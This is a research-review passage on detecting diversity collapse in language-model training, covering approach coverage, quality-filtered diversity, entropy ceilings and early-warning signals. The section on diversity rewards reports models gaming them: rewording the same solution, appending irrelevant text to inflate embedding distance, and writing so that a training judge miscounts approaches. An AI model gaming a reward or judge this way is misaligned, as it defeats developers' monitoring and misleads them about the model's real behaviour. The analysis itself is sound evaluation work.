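
Averaging over hundreds of prompts would help, because a measure that is right slightly more often than chance on each prompt can still detect a consistent change across all of them. But averaging won't remove errors that go in the same direction on every prompt, and a change in the model's writing style is likely to cause such errors.

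Detecting lost approaches also requires prompts that can be solved in several ways. With Lee and colleagues' selection procedure, 48.6% of the problems in OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level questions, had at least three workable approaches. Only 0.7% did in the grade-school set GSM8K, so a monitoring set of easy arithmetic would reveal almost nothing about lost approaches.

When a model loses approaches to a problem, majority voting over its solutions becomes less accurate. Lee and colleagues took sixteen solutions per problem from a small Qwen model and decided the answer by majority vote. The vote was right 58.1% of the time when all sixteen solutions followed one approach, and 64.9% of the time when they were split among four.

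Embeddings work for coarse comparisons. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted ideas into categories and found that 100 human ideas were clearly more spread out than 100 from a language model with default prompting (2.40 against 2.05 on its category distance). Embedding measures also ranked the default model's ideas as the least diverse of any group. The paper uses embeddings only to check this broad pattern, because they can confuse wording with meaning.

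### When training rewards diversity

Some developers try to prevent collapse by adding a diversity score to the reward in reinforcement learning. Training then rewards any change that raises the score, including rewording the same solution, which is usually easier than finding a new one.

Lee and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on math problems for 100 steps. They compared four reward schemes:

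- GRPO, the standard method here, samples a group of solutions to each problem and rewards only correctness.
- DQO also rewards embedding distance, through the determinant of the group's similarity matrix, which is larger when the embeddings are more spread out.
- DIVER-TD gives correct solutions a bonus for sharing few word sequences with the others.
- DIVER-ED gives correct solutions a bonus for equations that no other solution contains.

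Researchers measured approach coverage, the expected number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions to a problem. Only correct solutions count, so making fewer mistakes can't by itself lower a model's coverage.

| Training | Coverage, 3B model | Coverage, 7B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| DQO | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| DIVER-TD | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| DIVER-ED | 1.88 | 1.57 |

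Every trained model covered fewer approaches than its base model. On the 7B model, all three diversity rewards ended below plain GRPO. On the 3B model, two of them scored slightly higher than GRPO, but the difference was within the noise when each method was run with three random seeds. Across those runs, GRPO averaged 1.71, DQO 1.69, DIVER-TD 1.61 and DIVER-ED 1.75, with standard deviations of about 0.1. With Claude Sonnet 5 as a second judge, again no diversity reward preserved coverage significantly better than GRPO.

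DIVER did maintain the textual and equation diversity it rewarded. To find out where the textual gain came from, Lee and colleagues used the fact that an average over pairs splits into two parts:

average = a × W + (1 − a) × B,

where a is the share of pairs with the same approach, W is the average distance within an approach, and B is the average distance between approaches. From step 25 to step 100, 80.6% of the gain came from a rise in W. The model was writing up the same approaches in more varied ways.

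The same formula applies to average semantic distance, so rewording can also hide a collapse in that score. Suppose 60% of pairs share an approach, and the average distance is 0.10 for those pairs (W) and 0.20 for the rest (B). The overall average is 0.14. If the share rises to 80% and W rises to 0.13, the overall average becomes 0.144. The score has risen slightly, even though two random solutions are now more likely to use the same approach.

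Models can also raise the score more crudely, by adding irrelevant text. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), which introduced DQO, describes this on GSM8K. When the correctness reward depended only on the final answer, the model gave the right answer and then added random text, which made its responses longer and their embeddings more different. When the researchers multiplied the diversity reward by the response's similarity to the prompt, the model added irrelevant text that superficially resembled the prompt. The problem didn't appear when a reward model graded the whole response.

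*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that multiplying each answer's reward by its average distance to the others can rank a worse model above a nearly optimal one. For example, a model that always gives the same perfect answer gets a total reward of zero, because its answers are at distance zero from each other. A model that spreads its outputs evenly over ten poor answers, each worth 0.3 and at distance 1 from the rest, has an average distance of 0.9 and gets 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

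Researchers who design these rewards know about the risk. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), which introduced DIVER, caps the diversity bonus and gradually reduces its weight, because on hard problems the bonus is much easier to earn than the reward for a correct answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives diversity credit only to responses above a quality threshold and penalizes superficial differences. Caps and thresholds help keep a model from sacrificing quality for diversity, but Lee and colleagues' results for DIVER show that a model can still earn the bonus by rewording a correct solution.

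### A judge as the reward

If embeddings and word counts reward the wrong thing, a developer could reward what the judge measures instead. Lee and colleagues tried this on the 3B model with an open 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which grouped the correct solutions to each problem by approach during training. In the main version, each solution received a bonus of 1/√n, where n was the number of solutions in its group. Eight solutions would each receive about 0.35 if they all used one approach, and 0.5 if they were split evenly between two.

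Approach coverage under the diversity reward fell 18% from the base model by the Qwen judge's count, but 38% by the count of GPT-5.2, which played no part in the training. Under plain GRPO, it fell 16% and 22% respectively. A developer who used only the Qwen judge would have concluded that the diversity reward made little difference, but by GPT-5.2's count it made the collapse much worse. The model had apparently learned to write solutions that the Qwen judge would put in separate groups. Two other bonus formulas also ended with less coverage than GRPO by GPT-5.2's count. The experiment used only one size of model, so the effect may be weaker or stronger at other sizes.

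A developer who rewards a diversity metric therefore needs a different one to monitor the run. Changing only the encoder is probably not enough, because all five encoders that Lee and colleagues tested were poor at the finer comparisons, and a model that earns its reward by rewording could raise the average distance under any of them. The same caution applies, less strongly, when a developer chooses checkpoints or training settings by their average distance, because this also optimizes the metric even though it's not in the reward.

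In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) reward variety in genre, style, tone and named entities, mostly as labeled by a language model. They leave lexical and semantic distance out of the reward because a model could exploit them. In their experiments, semantic distance rose even though it wasn't rewarded. That is better evidence of diversity than a rise in a rewarded score, but it doesn't show that the model's plots became more varied, since semantic distance also responds to wording.

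A more direct way to monitor diversity would be to have a judge that plays no part in training count the distinct approaches or ideas. Lee and colleagues put the cost of grouping up to 64 solutions for each of 150 problems at about $7 per model. At that price, a developer could run the count at regular checkpoints and monitor the average pairwise distance the rest of the time.

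## Telling harmful narrowing from benign convergence

A falling average distance can mean that a model has stopped making mistakes or that it has stopped giving good alternatives. Suppose a model answers a math problem sixteen times and gets it right eight times. Pairs of correct solutions are 0.10 apart on average and all other pairs are 0.20 apart, so the overall average is 0.177. The average falls to 0.10 if training corrects the eight mistakes and leaves the correct solutions as varied as before, but also if training leaves the mistakes in place and shrinks every distance by 43%.

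### Quality control or homogenization

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that most of the diversity lost in post-training was not worth keeping. They had the Llama 2 7B base model and its chat version each answer 434 contested yes-or-no questions and 50 open questions from forums such as Reddit, five times per question. They measured similarity without embeddings, as the share of word stems that two answers have in common. On the contested questions, similarity rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model, while GPT-4's helpfulness rating rose from 2.2 to 4.8 out of 5.

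To identify what was missing from the chat model's answers, the study used GPT-4 to rate how much of each base model answer a chat answer already covered. On the forum questions, the base answers with the most new content were mostly unhelpful, and the helpful base answers mostly repeated points from the chat answer. The chat model's answers were also much longer (on the contested questions, they averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model), so one chat answer could contain points that the base model spread over several. The base model usually argued for yes or for no, whereas the chat model usually presented both sides.

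Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift between two kinds of pluralism. A model has distributional pluralism if different samples express different views, and Overton pluralism if a single answer covers the range of views. Average pairwise distance responds only to distributional pluralism, so sixteen balanced essays on the same question will look collapsed.

The results also show that answers can become more alike without any training. Adding a few example questions and good answers before each forum question raised the similarity among the base model's answers from 0.11 to 0.24, more than halfway to the chat model's 0.34, and made them much more helpful. Some convergence therefore seems to come with better answers, however a developer gets them.

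The evidence is limited because five samples per question will miss most rare views and the comparison covers mainly one small model from 2023. GPT-4 may also have rated base answers as unhelpful partly because they didn't read like a typical assistant's. Presenting both sides isn't always an improvement; for example, one of the contested questions is whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark.

Other researchers see a real loss. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) argues that when people's values differ, a homogeneous model's outputs are inevitably biased toward one part of the range. It cites Santurkar and colleagues, who found that fine-tuned models leaned left in their political opinions. Losing political opinions in training is different from correcting errors.

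Both descriptions can be true of the same model, so it makes more sense to ask how much each contributes.

### Where the Olmo 3 models lost their diversity

Karouzos and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to answer that. Their 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, each with about 7 billion parameters, consist of one base model and three lines that descend from it:

- The Think line reasons step by step before answering. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million reasoning examples from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
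- The Instruct line answers directly. Its training started from the fine-tuned Think model and continued with about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models.
- The RL-Zero line consists of six models that skipped fine-tuning and preference optimization and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The Think and Instruct lines each have one checkpoint per training stage. The 15 tasks cover summaries, code, reasoning, instruction following, stories and contested questions. With 16 samples per prompt, the average distance fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for the final Think model and 0.11 for the final Instruct model. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's score.

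| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss of diversity happened in fine-tuning, probably because two closely related teachers write similar answers. The broader Instruct data then restored a median of 40% of what the Think fine-tuning had removed, but preference optimization removed most of that gain. The two lines differ in more than the number of teachers, so the comparison can't isolate that cause, but it does show that the loss doesn't always come from the same training stage.

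The effect of each training stage also varies by task. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, preference optimization raised the Instruct line's distance by 21% of the base score, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37%.

Part of the diversity that RL-Zero preserved consisted of wrong answers. Its models solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems per attempt, close to the base model's 56% and far below the Think model's 93%. Someone who chose between these models by average distance alone would pick one that gets about half of the problems wrong.

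The same problem arose when Karouzos and colleagues tested the reasoning format by making the Think models skip their reasoning and answer directly. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points but the distance stayed at about 0.05, so the reasoning format wasn't causing the collapse. They conclude that suppressing the reasoning doesn't restore diversity on any task, but their scores for summaries of Reddit posts suggest otherwise. The distance between summaries doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, while the share that a judge preferred to a reference fell from 38% to 13%. The extra variety probably came from bad summaries.

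The low sampling temperature can't explain the fall, since the base model would have scored even higher at its recommended setting (0.37 instead of 0.32). Output length is harder to rule out. The team found no pattern between tasks' output lengths and their distances, but this doesn't show whether a model's score falls as its answers to the same task get longer.

### Counting only correct answers

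Six of the tasks have answers that a program can check. On these, Karouzos and colleagues computed quality-filtered diversity, which is the average distance over correct outputs only, and compared it with the average over all outputs. They left out prompts with fewer than two correct outputs. If the average over all outputs falls but the average over correct ones doesn't, training has removed errors. They summarize the comparison as the share of the fall that persists among correct outputs:

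share = (fall over correct outputs) / (fall over all outputs).

The table gives the published shares, along with the scores of the base model and the final Instruct model. IFEval tests whether a response obeys checkable instructions, such as a word limit. MBPP and HumanEval are sets of short programming problems.

| Task | Published share | All outputs | Correct outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
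| IFEval | 83% | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 |
| GSM8K | 57–64% | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 |
| Algebra | 57–64% | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 |
| Geometry | 57–64% | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 |
| MBPP | 38% | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 |
| HumanEval | under 10% | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 |

By these figures, most of the fall on IFEval is real narrowing, while nearly all of the fall on HumanEval comes from removing broken programs. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that both sides of the debate are right, each to a degree that depends on the task.

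That conclusion seems correct, but the shares are less certain. Shares calculated from the final models' scores are higher than the published ones: 91% to 95% on IFEval, 60% to 71% on the math sets, and 62% to 65% on MBPP. The difference matters most for MBPP, where error removal would be the larger part at the published 38% but the smaller part at 62%. A separate measure, which counts how many syntax-tree fragments differ between correct programs, supports the higher figure. On MBPP this structural distance fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think. On HumanEval it stayed at about 0.59 for Instruct and fell to 0.53 for Think.

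The share also understates real narrowing, as the example at the start of this section shows. When every distance shrinks by 43% and the number of mistakes stays the same, the average over all outputs falls by 0.077 and the average over correct outputs by 0.043. The share is therefore 57%, even though training removed no errors. Correct outputs start closer together, so the same percentage cut lowers their average by less. A share of about 60% on math therefore doesn't mean that the other 40% came from removing errors.

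Comparing percentage falls avoids this problem. From base to Instruct, the distance between correct MBPP programs fell by 70%, almost as much as the 76% for all programs. On the three math sets, the distance between correct outputs fell by 40% to 52%, compared with 49% to 61% for all outputs. The two falls differed widely only on HumanEval, where the distance fell by 26% among correct programs and 77% among all programs.

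Even the HumanEval result is less reliable than it looks. The base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems at least once in 16 attempts, so its score for correct programs is based on at most about 23 problems, probably easy ones. The Instruct model's score covers almost all 164. A fairer comparison would use only the problems on which both models have at least two correct outputs.

Filtering for correct answers removes only the bad responses that the check catches. IFEval counts a rambling, useless response as correct if it keeps to the word limit, so some of the narrowing there could still come from the model producing fewer bad responses. Average distance among correct answers also depends on an encoder that is poor at separating differences in method from differences in wording, which is why Lee and colleagues counted distinct approaches instead.

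### What the narrowing costs in majority votes

Similarity among the surviving answers may matter even when they are correct. One test is whether repeated sampling still helps. On GSM8K, a majority vote over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points, from 56% to 80%, but raised the Think model's by only 0.4 points.

This comparison is a little unfair, because a model that already gets 93% right has little to gain. A fairer one uses models with equal accuracy. On algebra problems, the Think model without its reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on math both solved about 49% per attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct solutions were about twice as far apart, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

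Varied correct solutions probably help majority voting indirectly. The vote counts only final answers, so differences in the wording or method of correct solutions don't affect the result. The vote is more likely to be right when the wrong answers differ, because they split their votes. Models with varied correct solutions probably make varied mistakes too.

Majority voting lowers accuracy when a model converges on wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it lowered the accuracy of every model Karouzos and colleagues tested, including the base model.

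Narrowing can also reverse the ranking of two models. On HumanEval, Think solved more problems than Instruct on a single attempt (88% against 81%), but Instruct solved more with sixteen attempts (98% against 96%). A developer who plans to sample many programs and test them all would do better with Instruct.

### Effective semantic diversity

Looking only at correct outputs shows whether good alternatives have disappeared. A user may care more about how many different good outputs a model gives in a fixed number of attempts. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) call this effective semantic diversity in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*.

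They measured it first on programs, because running a program shows what it does without any encoder or judge. They wrote 108 prompts that describe an input format and ask for a function that processes it, without saying what the function should compute. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program counts as valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something each time. Two programs count as the same if they give identical outputs on all the test inputs, however different their code looks. The score for a prompt is

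effective diversity = (number of distinct behaviors among valid programs) / 32.

Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 4 are valid, each with a different behavior. Its score, the number of distinct valid behaviors divided by the number of programs, is 4/32, or 0.125. After preference optimization, the model writes 24 valid programs with 8 different behaviors, which raises the score to 0.25. Many of the valid programs now repeat one another, which none did before, but the user gets eight different working programs instead of four. The average distance over all 32 programs could easily fall after this training, because the base model's 28 broken programs, each broken in its own way, are far apart.

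Shypula and colleagues found that models trained with preference optimization or reinforcement learning were less diverse than base and fine-tuned models by embedding distance, but more diverse than both by effective diversity. When they looked only at valid programs, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than the fine-tuned ones. The preference-tuned models' output had therefore narrowed, but the gain in working programs outweighed the narrowing.

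For stories, a language model judge replaced the test inputs. It rated the quality of each story and the dissimilarity of pairs, both from 0 to 1. The effective distance between two stories is the product of their quality scores and their dissimilarity. The table shows the averages, multiplied by 100, for four versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Version | Quality | Dissimilarity | Effective diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
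| Base | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
| Preference optimization | 88.8 | 30.7 | 18.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.7 | 24.8 | 19.0 |

By dissimilarity alone, the final model looks badly collapsed. By effective diversity, it is about twice as diverse as the base model.

The advantage of preference-optimized models over fine-tuned models is much less clear. Shypula and colleagues report a statistically significant gain for stories in this comparison too, but their raw scores hardly show it. Across the twelve cases where a fine-tuned model and its preference-optimized successor answered the same prompts, effective diversity averages 16.9 for both.

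The table also shows why effective diversity would make a poor alarm by itself. Between fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning, dissimilarity fell by 59% but effective diversity fell by only 4%. Quality enters the product twice, so its rise from 0.59 to 0.91 multiplied the score by 2.4 and almost offset the fall in dissimilarity. Someone who wants the most useful model can accept that trade, but detecting a loss of variety requires looking at quality and dissimilarity separately.

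### How much narrowing better accuracy requires

Some loss of diversity is unavoidable when a model improves, because it gives fewer wrong answers. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) calculated the size of this unavoidable loss for tic-tac-toe and three larger variants, using a search program to find the best moves in each position. Positions often have more than one best move.

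They measured diversity as the entropy of the model's moves in a given position. It is 0 bits if the model always plays the same move, 1 bit if it chooses evenly between two, and 2 bits if it chooses evenly among four. Suppose a position has n legal moves, k of them optimal, and the model plays an optimal move with probability p. Its entropy is highest when it spreads its optimal choices evenly over the k optimal moves and its mistakes evenly over the others. This gives the iso-accuracy entropy ceiling:

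H_max(p) = h(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂(n − k),

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The term h(p) is the uncertainty about whether the move will be optimal, and the other two terms are the uncertainty about which move it will be.

In a position with six legal moves, two of them optimal, the entropy of a model's move choices can be at most 2.5 bits at 50% accuracy, 1.92 bits at 80% and 1 bit at 100%. A model that starts at the maximum and improves from 50% to 80% must therefore lose at least 0.58 bits. If its entropy falls to 0.2 bits, the improvement accounts for only about a quarter of the loss. Even a model that plays perfectly can keep 1 bit by choosing the two optimal moves equally often.

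Sha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each game and tested it at four points during training, sampling eight moves in each of 200 positions per game. Diversity fell faster than accuracy rose. In most runs, entropy dropped sharply in the first few passes through the training data, and models often played the same move almost every time long before they played well. The models ended up well below the ceiling, so better accuracy could not account for all of the lost diversity.

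Only part of the gap below the ceiling comes from lost good moves. To reach the ceiling, a model must also spread its mistakes evenly over the bad moves, so one that always makes the same mistake falls below it without losing anything of value. Small samples also add to the gap. A player choosing uniformly at random among six moves would have a true entropy of 2.58 bits, but eight samples would give an estimate of only about 2.04 on average. This bias is larger at high entropy, so it can't explain the fast drop during training and, if anything, makes the drop look smaller than it was. A more direct measure would be the entropy among optimal moves only, which is the counterpart of average distance among correct answers.

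The most convincing evidence that good moves were lost comes from comparing two versions of the training data. One gave a single optimal move for each position, and the other gave all the optimal moves, with the same positions and number of examples. On positions from the training set, the models that reasoned before moving reached similar accuracy with either version, but they became almost deterministic when trained on single moves and kept substantially more entropy when trained on all the optimal moves. The additional loss was therefore avoidable and came from training on only one of several good answers. It is still unclear whether this carries over to stories or advice, where nobody can list all the good answers.

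### The right amount of diversity depends on the task

Most prompts don't have an exact number of good answers, the way a tic-tac-toe position has an exact number of good moves, but the type of task at least indicates what kind of variety to expect. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts prompts into eight task types.

| Type of task | Example | What should vary |
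| --- | --- | --- |
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Many correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice | A roll of an imaginary die | The option |
| Problem with one solution | The number of divisors of 196 | The method |
| Design problem | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The method |
| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
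| Creative writing | A riddle | Plot, tone, genre and so on |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | The viewpoint |

An average distance near zero is ideal when a prompt asks for the largest Spanish-speaking country, but it is a failure when a similar prompt asks for any Spanish-speaking country. When a prompt asks for the divisors of 196, the final answer should always be the same but the method can vary, and the average distance combines variation in the answer with variation in the method.

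In a small study, 11 people judged whether pairs of GPT-4o responses were meaningfully different. Over all 105 pairs, embedding distance correlated at about 0.8 with the majority judgment, and language model judges given a description of what should vary for each task type reached 0.9 or more. For questions with one correct answer, the correlation for embedding distance was only 0.43. Each task type had only 15 pairs, so the figures for single types are rough. But it makes sense that embeddings would do worst on questions with one correct answer, because two wordings of the same fact are some distance apart even though a user would see no meaningful difference.

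A developer who tries to increase diversity without considering the type of task can make the output worse. Jain and colleagues asked models for several "different" responses without saying what should differ. On factual questions with one correct answer, the models gave an average of about two different answers across five responses, so some of them had to be wrong. On math problems, the same request didn't produce different methods. When the prompt named the kind of variety that suited the task, the stronger models gave one answer to the factual questions and found two or three methods for the math problems.

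Jain and colleagues also report preliminary experiments in which the number of meaningfully different responses did not necessarily collapse during alignment training, even though other work had found that the randomness of individual tokens falls. This is compatible with the large falls in the Olmo 3 models, since the measures and models differ. But it means developers should check a fall in a general-purpose score against the kind of variety that matters for the task. They should at least report the average distance separately for each type of task, because a single average would combine welcome and unwelcome falls.

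### What no filter settles

Quality filters work best on tasks with checkable answers, where they are least needed. In the Olmo 3 study, six of the 15 tasks have a filtered score, and all six involve math, code or checkable instructions. There is no filtered score for the Think line's largest losses on contested questions or its 63% loss on stories, because no program can check whether a story is good or an opinion acceptable.

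A language model judge can do the check, as it did for the stories that Shypula and colleagues scored, but its biases then affect the result. Suppose a judge favors conventional stories, as human annotators tend to prefer familiar text. It will reject most of a base model's unusual stories, and the base model's stories that pass will resemble one another. The trained model's stories will be no more alike than those, so the whole fall in diversity will appear to come from the loss of low-quality stories. The filter would therefore hide narrowing caused by training on the same preference. Using a different judge from the one that supplied the training signal helps only if the two have different biases.

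Even a perfect quality filter wouldn't show which viewpoints have disappeared. Karouzos and colleagues distinguish distributional diversity (the statistical spread of outputs) from representational diversity (the presence of different perspectives), and their metrics measure only the spread. A model could vary its examples, tone and structure widely while always arguing for the same policy, or use one template for every answer while arguing for different policies.

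Karouzos and colleagues' results on PRISM's contested questions show how hard it is to tell harmful narrowing from benign convergence. Besides the average distance, they used a classifier that judges whether one answer implies or contradicts another. A score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh agreement. The base model scored 1.09, the final Think model 1.04 and the final Instruct model 0.95. So the Think model's answers still contradicted one another almost as much as the base model's, although their average distance had fallen by 78%. The Think model may have kept a range of opinions and expressed them in similar language, or it may have been inconsistent. The researchers say they can't tell which.

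Finding out which views are missing requires sorting the answers by the position they take, as Lake and colleagues did with yes, no and both, and comparing the result with a reference. The base model is a convenient reference but not obviously a fair one, since its mix of opinions reflects whatever text it trained on. A population survey is another option, and it fits the concern in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* about models that represent only part of the range of human values. But a developer then has to decide whose views to survey, and whether a model should match their proportions or present every major view in each answer. A model that perfectly presented every major view in each answer would have an average distance close to zero.

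## How early the score moves as collapse develops

Lead time is the number of training steps (or generations, in recursive training) between an alarm and the harm it warns of. If the average distance falls below the alarm's cut-off at step 200 and the model's answers first become measurably worse at step 260, the lead time is 60 steps. If the answers were already worse at step 180, the lead time is minus 20 steps.

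We found no study that measured how far ahead of collapse average distance changes in a language model. Researchers have timed other signals, some closely related to average distance, but the evidence for early warning is mostly weak.

### What a study has to show

Lead time is the time between the score's first move and the collapse, and each can be dated only to within the gap between checkpoints. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, a measured lead of 100 steps could be anything from almost zero to almost 200. Karouzos and colleagues' Think and Instruct checkpoints come only at the end of each training stage, so we can't tell from them whether diversity fell early or late within a stage.

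Measuring how early the score moves also requires dating the harm with a measurement that doesn't use the score. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) uses a good candidate, pass@256, which is the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts. On one of the paper's benchmarks, pass@256 was 1.1 points below the base model's after 5 epochs (passes through the training data) and 3.6 points below after 10. Single-attempt accuracy was 7.8 points above the base model's after 5 epochs and 8.8 points above after 10, so a developer who tracked only that measure would have missed the harm.

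A noisy measure of harm can make a signal look earlier than it is. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about one practitioner's failed and successful runs, describes choosing checkpoints with tests of about 36 questions. When accuracy is near 50%, the 95% margin of error on such a test is about 16 points, compared with 4.4 points for 500 questions. A 5-point loss could go unnoticed on the small test for a long time, and any signal that moved in the meantime would seem to be an early warning.

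Finally, a study needs healthy runs for comparison. Token entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, tends to fall in successful reinforcement learning too. A fall in entropy will therefore come before almost any later failure, whether or not the two are related.

### Recursive training

*Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) recorded when token entropy fell and when perplexity rose as language models were trained on earlier models' output. Zhang trained a small model on simple stories, then trained each new generation on a growing share of text from the previous one. An alarm went off when token entropy, averaged over 2,000 fixed prompts, fell below half its starting value. A model counted as collapsed once its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts real text, passed five times its lowest value so far and stayed there.

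Over five runs, the median alarm came at generation 4 and the median collapse at generation 6. Zhang reports that the alarm came first in all five runs, but the published quartiles contradict this. The quartiles are generations 4 and 6 for the alarm, and both are generation 6 for collapse. If they were computed in the usual way for five runs, two alarms came at generation 6 or later and at most one collapse came after generation 6, so in at least one run the alarm did not come before the collapse. The alarm rule was also somewhat flexible. When entropy alone was ambiguous, Zhang took the earlier of two dates, one from entropy and one from changes in the model's internal representations.

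A second experiment with GPT-2 shows how much the lead time depends on the definition of harm. Each cell gives entropy, then perplexity. In the regulated run, the software cut the share of synthetic text whenever entropy fell.

| Generation | No safeguards | 10% real text | Regulated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.48, 30.9 | 3.48, 30.9 | 3.48, 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07, 25.7 | 2.15, 27.8 | 3.07, 25.7 |
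| 2 | 2.64, 23.0 | 1.69, 32.9 | 2.80, 23.4 |
| 3 | 2.12, 25.2 | 1.71, 34.0 | 2.63, 21.9 |
| 4 | 1.25, 50.1 | 1.79, 33.8 | 2.51, 21.5 |
| 7 | 0.87, 130.0 | 1.98, 31.9 | 2.55, 20.2 |
| 10 | 0.78, 208.0 | 2.21, 29.7 | 2.46, 21.0 |

Without safeguards, entropy fell below half its starting value (1.74) at generation 4, three generations before perplexity passed five times its minimum. But perplexity had already doubled by generation 4, so an alarm triggered by the entropy drop gave no advance warning if doubling counts as harm, and came one generation late if any rise counts.

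Entropy started to fall while perplexity was still improving, so a more sensitive cut-off would have fired sooner, but it would also have fired on healthy runs. The regulated run lost up to 29% of its entropy while its perplexity improved by about a third. The run with 10% real text triggered a false alarm even at the original cut-off, because its entropy fell below 1.74 at generation 2 but its perplexity never came close to five times its minimum. By generation 10, its perplexity was slightly better than at the start.

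Zhang also tested how hard it was to repair the damage at different points in one of the story runs. With a small dose of real data (0.5% of the mix, for 400 steps), the checkpoints from generations 2, 4, 6 and 8 recovered to perplexities of 64, 57, 92 and 124. With 10% real data for 1,600 steps, all four recovered to between 37 and 41. Repair was therefore no harder at generation 4 than at generation 2, and it became harder at about the time the collapse was visible anyway. That weakens the case for an early warning, though it's only one run.

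### The spectrum of the embeddings

Token entropy doesn't directly measure anything about embeddings. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, came closer to measuring average distance by embedding a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts with a fixed encoder, MiniLM. They trained a small model, OPT-125M, for 50 generations on its own continuations of technical documentation, with no real text mixed in. In one run, every generation restarted from the original model, while in the other, each generation continued from the previous one's weights, so damage could accumulate.

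Their measure is the log-determinant, which is the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues of the embeddings' 384-by-384 Gram matrix. The average distance adds up the variance in every direction, so the widest directions dominate it. In the log-determinant, a tenfold shrinkage counts the same in a narrow direction as in a wide one, so it should respond sooner when a model loses its rarer kinds of answer. The table shows the change since generation 0. A change of −100 means that the eigenvalues shrank by about 23% on average.

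| Generation | Restarted each time | Weights carried forward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −87 | −70 |
| 4 | −109 | −103 |
| 6 | −135 | −156 |
| 7 | −145 | −277 |
| 11 | −172 | −656 |
| 16 | −169 | −266 |
| 20 | −136 | −1,223 |
| 50 | −151 | −1,537 |

The two runs look almost the same for six generations, so the early fall couldn't be used to predict which one would become severe. An alarm set at −200 would have caught the severe run at generation 7 and never gone off for the mild one, but it's easy to pick a good cut-off after seeing both curves. The severe run also seemed to recover between generations 11 and 16, which could have falsely reassured a developer, but by generation 20 it had fallen much further than before.

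Gu and colleagues say that the log-determinant can fall before the text becomes visibly repetitive. Their evidence is a plot in which they rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1. This rescaling makes a curve with a large late spike look flat early on, even if it was already rising. They deliberately left out perplexity and don't say when repetition became harmful, so readers can't calculate a lead time. The restarted run was also unhealthy, since its share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.73 to 0.33, not much better than the severe run's fall from 0.72 to 0.25.

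In the restarted run, the log-determinant for creative prompts fell by 98 in the first generation and by a total of 198 by the second. For neutral, factual prompts, it rose by 5 and then fell to 17 below the start. The groups contain different numbers of prompts, and their scores are noisy, but it makes sense that answers to open-ended prompts would narrow first, since they have more variety to lose. Average distance would probably also give later warnings if the monitoring set were full of factual questions.

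### Reward variance

In reinforcement learning, the software already assigns rewards to several answers to each prompt, so the spread of those rewards can be recorded without further scoring. *RAGEN* (2025) trained language model agents on multi-step tasks and found that their varied early reasoning often collapsed into fixed templates. It recommends the standard deviation of the reward as an early sign of this collapse. In a simple gambling task, the standard deviation reached its minimum near step 70, before the average reward peaked near step 120. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, both measures collapsed near step 10.

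The signal gave a 50-step lead in one task and none in the other. In the first task, a developer would have had fewer than 50 steps of warning, because nobody can recognize a minimum until the signal has started to rise again.

Reward variance also falls when training goes well. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and the model is right with probability p, the standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.50 when the model gets half its answers right, 0.22 when it gets 95% right, and zero when it gets all of them right or all of them wrong. *RAGEN-2* (2026) reports that the variance collapsed late in training on Sokoban, as the model improved and fewer prompts remained hard.

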